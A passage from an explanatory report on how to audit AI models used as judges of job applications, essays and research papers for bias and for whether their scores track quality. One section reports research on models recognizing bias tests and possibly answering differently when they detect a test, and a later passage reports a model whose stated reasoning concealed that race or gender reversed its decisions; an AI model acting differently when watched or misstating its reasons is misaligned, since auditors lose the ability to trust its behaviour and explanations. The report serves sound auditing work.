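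In a main test chosen in advance, Vohra and Ravikiran found no reversal of the gap between Black and white job applicants between rating and ranking. The gap differed by an estimated 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this test alone could not rule out a reversal as small as Lukk's. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of tests.

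A small advantage in ratings may still be real. Job applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half of Lukk's figure, and loan applications with Black names scored 0.045 points higher. Both intervals excluded zero before the correction.

The main test also looked, oddly, at Black applicants, although Lukk had found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants. For Asian job applicants, the interval for a change between formats runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, too wide to rule out much. Vohra and Ravikiran also let models rank candidates as equal, while the earlier audits forced an order. When they gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, both effects were in the direction Lukk had found, but neither was significant. Their study is good evidence that format does not reverse large biases in hiring, but weaker evidence against a reversal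 as small as the one in dispute.

Entirely different kinds of test disagree more. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were the most biased. The direction of the bias also depended on the test format. Models mostly favored women when they had to choose between two equal job candidates, but their free descriptions of people in various occupations followed male stereotypes. A single test is therefore very weak evidence for a vendor's claim that its model is less biased than a competitor's.

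### What a finding of no bias is worth

A test may find no gap because the judge is fair or because the test is too weak. One way to tell is to use planted controls. Vohra and Ravikiran added four gaps of known size to their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them:

| Planted gap | Gap found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
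| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger gaps, but its results for the two smaller ones could be due to chance. Lukk's gaps are of the smaller size, so we can't tell from these controls whether those gaps exist in triage.

An equivalence bound is more informative, because it gives the largest gap that is still compatible with the data:

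equivalence bound = size of the estimated gap + 1.645 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the test with new data. Before looking at the results, the auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. If the upper bound on the gap's size is below the margin, the auditor can say that any gap is too small to matter, which is a much stronger statement than "no significant difference".

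For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran set the ranking margin at 0.067 places, the largest ranking gap that Lukk reported. After 150 sets of candidates, their bound was 0.174 places, so they could not rule out a gap as large as the margin. They added 600 sets, and the estimated gap between Black and white applicants was then 0.008 places, with a standard error of 0.027. The resulting bound of 0.052 was within the margin. They disclose that they decided to add the sets after seeing the first result.

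The study's other bounds are less reassuring. The bound for hiring ratings was 0.084 points, below the margin of 0.090, but an advantage of 0.08 points remains possible. For rankings, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 places in triage.

The result also depends on the chosen margin. Guey and colleagues found American and Chinese models equally biased on average with a margin of 0.1, but the same data no longer supported that conclusion with a margin of 0.08. An employer should set the margin before the audit, based on how many applicants a gap would affect.

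Vohra and Ravikiran's findings have further limits. They used only 12 synthetic profiles per field. Names were the only identity signal, so the models might still react to a dialect or a photo. The researchers also turned off hidden reasoning in every model except Gemini, which doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off. When they turned reasoning on for two models, the advantage for Black names in hiring ratings nearly disappeared.

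### When the model recognizes the test

Four identical applications under four names look like a bias test, and a model may answer differently because of that. In Lukk's study, when the appeals differed only in the claimants' race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the appeals also told different stories, which disguised the test, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of cases, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

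Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. That may be true, but some of the increase could be chance. The dollar figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random variation pushes them above zero even without bias. The amounts probably vary more when the stories differ, which would raise the figures further.

Vohra and Ravikiran added sets in which race did not vary. They then showed each model its own earlier request in a new conversation and asked what the request was for.

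| What differed within the set of four | Models ranked all four equal | Called it a fairness test, multiple choice | Called it a fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only race | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Race and the application | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| The application, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models ranked candidates as equal when they differed only in race, but they did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models were concealing racial preferences. The instructions allowed ties, and the applications were otherwise identical. An auditor can neither detect bias nor rule it out with such sets, and should use applications that differ in quality when ranking candidates side by side.

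The table also shows that the measured rate of recognition depends on how the question is asked. Given a list of possible purposes, models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the sets with no racial difference, but they named that purpose for only 5% when asked to describe it in their own words. An auditor who wants to know whether a disguise works should ask the open-ended question.

When the request contained a single application, no model described it as a fairness test in its own words. This favors the ordinary paired test, in which the model sees each version in a separate conversation. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, and each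 major company's newest model did best. Those transcripts were chats and coding sessions, not job applications.

A model that recognizes a bias test won't necessarily change its verdict. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), Gao and Kreiss asked six small open models to choose pronouns for people with various physical traits. The models used "he" less and "they" more when the wording resembled a bias test, but choosing a pronoun is very different from judging an application. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. An auditor can find out whether a particular judge changes its verdicts by running the test both openly and in disguise.

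### When the test creates the gap

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study shows only that order can matter about as much as race or gender. Still, an auditor who always listed the white applicant first would have measured a larger gap than Lukk's from order alone. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by listing candidates of each race in each position equally often.

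A worse error appeared in one of their own checks. They reworded the hiring prompt to test whether the results would change, and under one version the small advantage for Black names seemed to turn into a penalty of 0.32. This happened because their schedule had given Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original prompt, compared with 3.39 for the applications that received white names. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01. They then reassigned the names evenly and again found no effect.

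An auditor can easily end up comparing groups of names on different resumes. This happens, for example, if the auditor goes through 12 resumes in order while rotating through four groups of names. Because 12 is a multiple of four, each resume gets a name from the same group on every pass. Differences in quality between the resumes can then look like bias, and more passes would make the false gap look more certain. The auditor can catch the mistake by scoring all the resumes without names and checking that each group's resumes have the same average score. Any smaller sample taken from a balanced audit needs the same check.

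### When opposite effects cancel out

Names can affect marks even when the average gap is zero. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to mark the writing quality of four of his own texts from 0 to 10. The texts had never been online, and he changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked each text 152 times under each of six filenames, giving 10,944 marks. The table shows how many points a text gained or lost under Chen's name compared with Sergey's.

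| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess article | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini's average penalty for Chen is tiny, but it combines a bonus of 0.24 points on one text with a penalty of 0.35 on another. Each figure is based on 152 marks, so neither is likely to be noise. But the models may not have been reacting to ethnicity. Popov compared one Chinese name with one Russian name, and two Chinese names might have differed just as much. An auditor needs several names per group to tell.

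Popov then repeated the test on 90 texts written by the three companies' models, using eight filenames and collecting 25,920 marks. He divided the effect of the filenames into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a part that changes with the text. A filename that added 0.1 points to every text would have only a persistent effect, while one that added 0.3 points to half the texts and took 0.3 from the rest would have no persistent effect. The persistent part made up about 64% of the filename-related variance for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude.

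All three models consistently marked texts labeled as a language model's work 0.11 to 0.13 points below texts labeled with a human name. Yet on Popov's own four texts, Claude had given 0.12 points more under LLM labels than under the other labels he compared them with. The comparisons differ slightly, but the reversal suggests that four documents are too few to generalize from, however often a model marks them.

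Popov also found self-preference, a model's tendency to score text by its own model family above other text, in GPT and Gemini. When the filename didn't name an author, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini scored its own 0.55 points higher, but Claude scored its own 0.28 points lower.

The same canceling can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 applicants under two names, and 50 succeed only under the first and 50 only under the second. The average gap is zero, though 10% of the pairs are discordant. If the model changes its decision on only 2% of files when the auditor reruns them unchanged, names probably decided the outcome for most of those 100 people. An audit should therefore measure and compare these two rates.

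### When the tested model is not the product

Vendors of hiring tools usually give the model a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't see) and often connect it to other software. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) found in *Position is Power* that the same demographic information could bias a model differently depending on whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message. The model's developer and the vendors that build on it can each add instructions without seeing the others', so even the employer may not know the full prompt.

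Realistic details can also reveal a bias that a simple test misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that showed almost no bias in a basic hiring test. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. The gaps favored Black and female candidates, even though every prompt warned against discrimination. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compared 18 models and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias.

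Even the way a file reaches the model can matter. Popov gave one exam answer to Claude in three ways:

| How Claude received the text | Mark with no author in the filename | Change when the filename named Claude |
|---|---|---|
| In a prompt sent through a routing service | 3.56 | +0.69 |
| In a prompt from another Claude model | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| As an uploaded file | 4.77 | −0.28 |

This result came from one text and one model. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, by contrast, having the models return their decisions through a software function instead of as text made no difference. An auditor can't know in advance which details matter, so the safest approach is to submit the files through the finished product, as an applicant would.

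Audits also go out of date. Gao and colleagues found that hiring bias reversed between model generations, and a model may also change while its name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in startups that were identical except for their founders' names and universities. A year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same dated version of GPT-4.1. The advantage of an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth, and an advantage for French names over white American ones had disappeared.

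The overall pattern of bias had changed significantly, but no single change was significant once Facchini treated names, rather than requests, as the independent observations. Facchini also had no record of which model had answered in the first year. An auditor should save the model version that the vendor's system returns with each reply.

Replacing a model can change the form its bias takes. DeepSeek's older model favored graduates of elite universities mainly by giving them more money, while its successor favored them mainly by funding them more often. Anyone who repeated the audit but looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have thought that the bias had shrunk. New York City lets employers rely on an audit for a year, but no vendor that Facchini examined promised more than six months' notice before retiring a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice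 for a model in the study and gave three.

### A checklist for reading an audit

- Did the auditor test the finished product, with its own prompts, tools and settings, or only the model behind it?
- Which version did the auditor test, when, and do applicants still face that version?
- Does the format match the real decision, whether that is a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking?
- Did every group get the same files, and appear equally often in each position on a list?
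- How many files did the auditor use, and how many names for each group?
- Which comparison did the auditor choose in advance, and how many others did they try?
- If the audit found no gap, how large a gap could it have missed? Look for an equivalence bound, a margin chosen beforehand, and a planted control about as small as the gap that would matter.
- How many pairs were discordant in each direction, and how often did the verdict change when nothing in the file had changed?
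- How did the auditor count refusals and unreadable answers?

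## Whether scores track quality

A judge that gave every file a seven would pass most tests for bias. Changing the name would never change the score, no pair would be discordant, and every group would have an impact ratio of one. The judge would also be useless, because its scores wouldn't distinguish good work from bad. An audit therefore has to measure how closely scores track quality as well as test for bias.

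### Harsh and lenient reviewers

Conference organizers had already faced this problem with human reviewers. Each reviewer reads only a few papers, and some score much more harshly than others, so a paper's score depends partly on who read it. Suppose a harsh reviewer and a lenient one score four papers each, and the conference can accept only three.

| Paper | Reviewer | Score | Score minus the reviewer's average |
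|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harsh | 6 | +2.0 |
| B | Harsh | 4 | 0.0 |
| C | Harsh | 3 | −1.0 |
| D | Harsh | 3 | −1.0 |
| E | Lenient | 9 | +1.5 |
| F | Lenient | 8 | +0.5 |
| G | Lenient | 7 | −0.5 |
| H | Lenient | 6 | −1.5 |

On the raw scores, the conference accepts E, F and G. After the adjustment, A moves into first place and G loses its place.

The adjustment assumes that both reviewers received equally good papers, but with only four each, they may not have. If the papers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, luck alone will often make two reviewers' averages differ by about a point. The gap here is 3.5 points, which luck is unlikely to explain. If it had been one point, the adjustment might mostly have penalized papers for being in a strong batch.

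It also assumes that a harsh reviewer is equally harsh on every paper. Organizers can relax this assumption by dividing each reviewer's scores by their spread, as Kim and colleagues did with ICML's area chairs, but that wouldn't correct for a reviewer who makes fine distinctions among weak papers and gives every decent one a 9. Wang and Shah (2018) say in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that real reviewers often violate these simple models. They quote John Langford, a program chair of ICML 2012, who tried normalizing scores and found it "significantly harmful".

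Many researchers therefore use only each reviewer's ranking of the papers. Harshness can't affect that ranking, as long as the reviewer gives better papers higher scores. But nobody in the example read both A and G, so the two rankings don't show which is better. Organizers can link the batches by giving both reviewers some of the same papers. If one reviewer puts A above a shared paper and the other puts G below it, A ranks above G.

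Scores do contain a little information that rankings lack, even when nobody knows how harsh the reviewers are. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers a 9 and the worse one an 8, while a harsh reviewer would give them a 4 and a 3. Each reviewer gets one paper at random. The scores will be 9 and 3 if the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, and 8 and 4 otherwise. Picking the higher score is right only half the time, but the lead is larger when that choice is right. Wang and Shah use this by picking the higher-scoring paper with a probability that grows with its lead:

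probability = ½ × [1 + lead ÷ (1 + lead)]

This rule picks the better paper 93% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, or 51.4% overall. It provably beats a coin toss whatever scales the reviewers use. But the gain here is tiny and authors are unlikely to welcome a lottery, so shared papers are the more practical solution.

A single LLM judge can score every file, and if it is equally harsh on all of them, its harshness doesn't affect the ranking. Differences in harshness matter again when an institution changes models or uses several. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three models read the same chatbot answers and flagged any that refused a request or warned of danger. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8% of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2%.

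GPT and Claude agreed on 77% of the answers. The 22.6-point difference between their rates accounts for almost all of the other 23%, so GPT was the stricter judge in almost every disagreement. When models give numerical scores, an institution switching from one model to another can have both score the same few hundred files, then set the new model's cutoff so that the same share passes.

### Two models that liked almost everything

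Changing the cutoff can't help if a model barely distinguishes good work from bad. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, on 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of these, 50 were clear accepts, 50 were borderline and 50 were clear rejects, based on human reviewers' scores. The other 15 were original versions of accepted papers that Alharbi recovered from the Internet Archive, because the public copies of accepted papers are usually revised after review. The submission deadline fell after both models' training data ended, so they could not have memorized the papers. Alharbi varied the figures, affiliations and instructions and collected 9,900 reviews.

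On a ten-point scale, human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. The models' averages for every group were between 7.0 and 8.1, and without the figures they were between 7.0 and 7.2. Subtracting a few points would bring the models' scores closer to the human average but would not separate the groups. Stretching the scores would magnify the noise along with any real differences.

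Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. One abstract, for instance, claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. The contradicting evidence stayed in the paper, so a careful reader could find each error. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check numbers and claims against the results, tables and figures. Pixtral caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims under the ordinary prompt, but neither model noticed any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy got worse where the tables showed it improving. With the figures included, the models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Half of the reviews written without the figures described figures anyway.

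Pixtral also proposed the errors and decided which reviews had found them, which may have inflated its own results, although human judgment agreed with 92% of the 63 decisions checked. Alharbi had no human reviewers look for the same errors. In Okike's study, orthopedics reviewers found fewer than one in five of the errors they were tested on, so people might not have done much better.

### How newer models do

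Newer models find far more errors than Alharbi's, which are well behind the best available. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as contradictions. The table shows the share of errors in the astrophysics papers that three models found when given a one-sentence request for a referee report and when given 978 lines of instructions.

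| Model | One sentence | 978 lines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |

On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81.1% of the errors when given the long instructions. All three companies have since released newer models, so the best current results are probably higher. In the astrophysics papers, citation errors were the hardest to find, and most systems found about a quarter of them or fewer. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 46.7% by retrieving and reading the cited papers. A small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews found almost no errors. Its size may be part of the reason, but training it to write like a reviewer clearly did not teach it to check a paper.

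A test on psychology papers gave similar results. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

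Another test gave much lower figures. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that its own system found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, while three others running on a much larger model found 15% to 21%. It counted an error only if the final review listed it as a weakness, which excluded some that its system had recorded only in its working notes. An auditor should count errors the same way, because editors and authors see only the review.

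Detection rates mean little without a false-alarm rate, since a judge that objects to everything will catch every error. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one open model reported "clear errors" in almost all the published articles it read. Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review clean copies, and most had false-alarm rates below 10%. Litvak did not check the comments that matched no planted error. Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and caught 52. The ranking might change if wrong objections counted against a system.

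Planting errors in a piece of work is useful because the auditor knows its score should fall. The method also works outside peer review. For example, an auditor could delete a required license from a strong resume or reverse a key fact in a good essay, then check whether the score falls. But the method can't show whether a judge recognizes an important question or an original argument, and planted errors may differ from the ones people make.

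### What agreement statistics miss

Most developers use a simpler test, which compares the model's scores with human ones. The result depends heavily on the statistic. Exact agreement is the share of files on which both give the same mark. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, and ignores any constant difference between them. Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure for essay scoring, penalizes large differences more than small ones and compares the total with chance:

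kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the marks ÷ average squared difference if the marks were paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges from the table of five essays at the start show how the statistics differ. Judge 3 marked every essay two points too low, so the average squared difference between its marks and the agreed marks is 4. Pairing each of its marks with every agreed mark gives an average squared difference of 8, so kappa is 1 − 4 ÷ 8, or 0.50.

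| Judge | Fault | Exact agreement | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marks minority students two points too low | 60% | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Noisy | 0% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 3 | Marks everyone two points too low | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The biased judge ranks first on exact agreement, the harsh judge on correlation, and the noisy judge on kappa. Kappa is the same for the biased and harsh judges. A vendor could honestly report any one of these figures, so an institution should ask for all three, along with the average error for each group.

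A model's decisions can match human decisions fairly often even if the model barely distinguishes between papers. Alharbi had Qwen act as an editor, and its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6 produced the same agreement rate. Because the models' averages were above 7 for every group, that rule accepts nearly everything, and the 60.6% probably just reflects the share of sampled papers the conference had accepted.

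Ranking models by their agreement with biased human scores can put a biased model above an accurate one. If a school used Judge 1's marks as its standard, a model that copied the bias would have a kappa of 1.00, while a model that gave every essay the right mark would have 0.50.

### When the experts disagree

Noise in human scores also limits how well even a perfect judge can do. At WSDM, two blinded reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.38. If reviewers' errors are independent, a judge who knew every paper's true quality would have this correlation with their average score:

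perfect judge's correlation = √[k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)]

Here k is the number of reviewers per paper and r is the correlation between two reviewers. The result is 0.62 with one reviewer and 0.84 with four. A model with a correlation of 0.6 might therefore be nearly perfect or fairly poor, depending on how many people scored each paper. Collecting several independent scores makes the standard more reliable.

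Experts may disagree even more about work that nobody has done yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, about the same as a coin toss.

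The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In about 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. Others were harder to resolve because the researchers expected different techniques to work or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

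The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, and the others were within the range of chance. If 19 people guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best of them would typically also get about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders.

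In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had been able to talk to each other but the models had not. The objection to comparing 60% with 77% is fair, because the researchers did no better than chance before they talked. The same page reports that Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. The test is good evidence that these models did not share this small group's preferences, but weaker evidence that their judgment was worse.

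### Using later outcomes

Comparing scores with later outcomes avoids the need for experts to agree. Uchida tested human judges this way by following conference submissions for five years. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations and tests whether models can predict the order. But some authors may attract citations because they are famous, so a model could score well by favoring them rather than by judging quality. Performance ratings at work have a similar problem if managers are biased.

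An experiment with a measurable result is a better standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate coding program ran the experiments for every model. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Designing one's own experiments is different from judging other people's proposals, and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* results. Still, *TASTE* alone would be a poor basis for concluding that models lack research judgment.

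### When scores bunch together

Scores that cluster in a narrow range can make bias look smaller than it is. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral gave papers an average of 7.13 under prestigious affiliations and 7.08 under obscure ones. Alharbi counts this as no effect, and the gap may be chance. But when papers are grouped by their human ratings, from clear reject to clear accept, Pixtral's averages for the groups vary so little that 0.05 points is about a quarter of their range. A quarter of the range between those groups on the human scale is almost a full point.

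A small shift can also change many decisions if most applicants are close to the cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and one group's names lower its members' scores by 0.06 points. The table shows the share of that group who get an interview under two cutoffs.

| Standard deviation of scores | Cutoff that half of other applicants pass | Cutoff that 10% of other applicants pass |
|---|---|---|
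| 1.5 points | 48% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 points | 42% | 6.9% |

The penalty barely matters when scores are widely spread, but when scores are bunched and the cutoff is stricter, the impact ratio is 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule. An auditor should therefore report a gap in points, in standard deviations, and as the share of decisions it changes.

Rounding can hide a penalty. If a model gives nearly everyone a 7, a name that slightly lowers the model's assessment may never push the score down to a 6. The auditor can ask for decimal scores, provided the institution could use them too, or have the model compare files directly. Before trusting a finding of no bias, the auditor should also submit versions of the same files with serious errors added. If the scores don't fall, the judge may appear unbiased only because its scores barely respond to anything in the files.

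## What audits of hiring have found

The earliest audits of language models in hiring often found a preference for white applicants. Most later ones have found either no clear preference or a small one for women and minority applicants. Part of that change seems real, but the audits also tested different kinds of models and used different methods to get a verdict.

### Text matching and GPT-3.5

The most one-sided result against Black applicants comes from software that ranks resumes by their similarity to a job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave 554 real resumes the surname Williams and first names typical of Black or white men or women. Three text-similarity models compared the resumes with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names did significantly better than Black names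 in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names did better than men's in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, Black men did worse than another group every time.

The 85.1% is a share of tests, so it doesn't measure how large the gaps were. The result also depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan mainly used white names that were more common than the Black names, as they are in the US population. Using equally common names could reverse which group was favored in most tests. Shortening the resumes, which makes the name a larger part of the text, produced up to 22.2% more biased outcomes.

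Researchers have repeatedly audited GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with contradictory results. Two teams tested the same June 2023 version. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation, according to *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*.

The largest of these audits, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher and Black women 0.38 points higher, but Black men scored 0.30 points lower. Averaged over men and women, the gap between Black and white applicants was only 0.07 points. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about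 35% of applicants would get a job. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

### Small advantages for women and minorities

In the Texas teaching study, Gaebler and colleagues tested eleven models from 2023 and 2024 and found them "slightly favoring women and non-White candidates". The gaps were smaller for the two Mistral models. GPT-3.5 also favored women and minority applicants, even when the researchers gave it only the resumes, without the interview transcripts.

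A model that gives minority names a small advantage can still select few minority applicants. When Gaebler and colleagues compared selection rates among the real applicants, almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant gave its top rating to no Black or Hispanic applicant, so their impact ratio at that cutoff was zero. Small samples or real differences between the groups' applications may explain some of these ratios.

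### Fourteen models compared

In the broadest comparison across model generations, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight companies on 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in race, and 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs who differed only in gender. The table shows the gaps in callback rates in percentage points. A positive number means the model favored white applicants or men.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
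|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss 120B | August 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
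| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | −0.40* | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

\* Chance could explain this gap, after correction for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.

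After the correction, seven of the 13 later models favored Black names and none favored white names. Nine of the 12 later models tested on gender favored women and none favored men. This is strong evidence that recent models do not generally favor white men in this kind of test.

The evidence that models favored them in 2023 is much weaker, because it comes only from GPT-3.5 Turbo and conflicts with other audits of GPT-3.5.

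| Audit of GPT-3.5 | What the model judged | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Invented resumes, scored 0 to 100 | Black men below white men, Black women above them | Women higher |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real applications, rated 1 to 5 | Minority applicants slightly higher | Women higher |
| Gao and colleagues | Short invented profiles, yes or no | White applicants higher | Men higher |

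The Texas study, by Gaebler and colleagues, also included two 2023 models, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, and its models tended to favor minority applicants. It used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Gao and colleagues don't say which dated version they used. If they used the same one, the GPT-3.5 Turbo comparison includes no 2023 model, and the two audits disagree because of their design.

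Black men still seem to do worse with some later models. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues' account of their 2025 results, reports that leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, favored women and put Black men at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues average the racial gap over men and women, so a bonus for Black women could hide a penalty for Black men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the change came from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Gaebler and colleagues proposed the same cause. Neither team tested this plausible explanation, which would require auditing the same model before and after post-training. There is limited evidence for it in Wilson and Caliskan's study, where three models derived from Mistral 7B favored white names, while Mistral's own chat version did not in the Texas study.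 But Wilson and Caliskan measured similarity and the Texas study asked for a rating, so the difference in method could also explain the results.

Gao and colleagues make two further claims that depend on very few models. They say that the race and gender gaps rise and fall together, which would point to a common cause. The correlation in their figures is about 0.3 across all 13 models, but slightly below zero without GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also suggest that models have moved toward neutrality as training methods matured. OpenAI's three commercial models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

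Most of the commercial models in the table are also small, cheap versions, and OpenAI's newer ones answered without reasoning, so the gaps may differ in the models employers use.

Other recent work has found even less bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three current models and first confirmed that they could distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the instructions and adding language about cultural fit, but the race and gender gaps stayed very small. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in any of their planned comparisons.

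### How company details and job ads change the result

Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their hiring prompts, including material from Meta's careers page. With this material, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

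Meta praises diversity on its page, so Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity. The gaps stayed about the same size, which suggests that the models were not just following the company's stated wishes. The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Changing the race or gender signal reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 resumes, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

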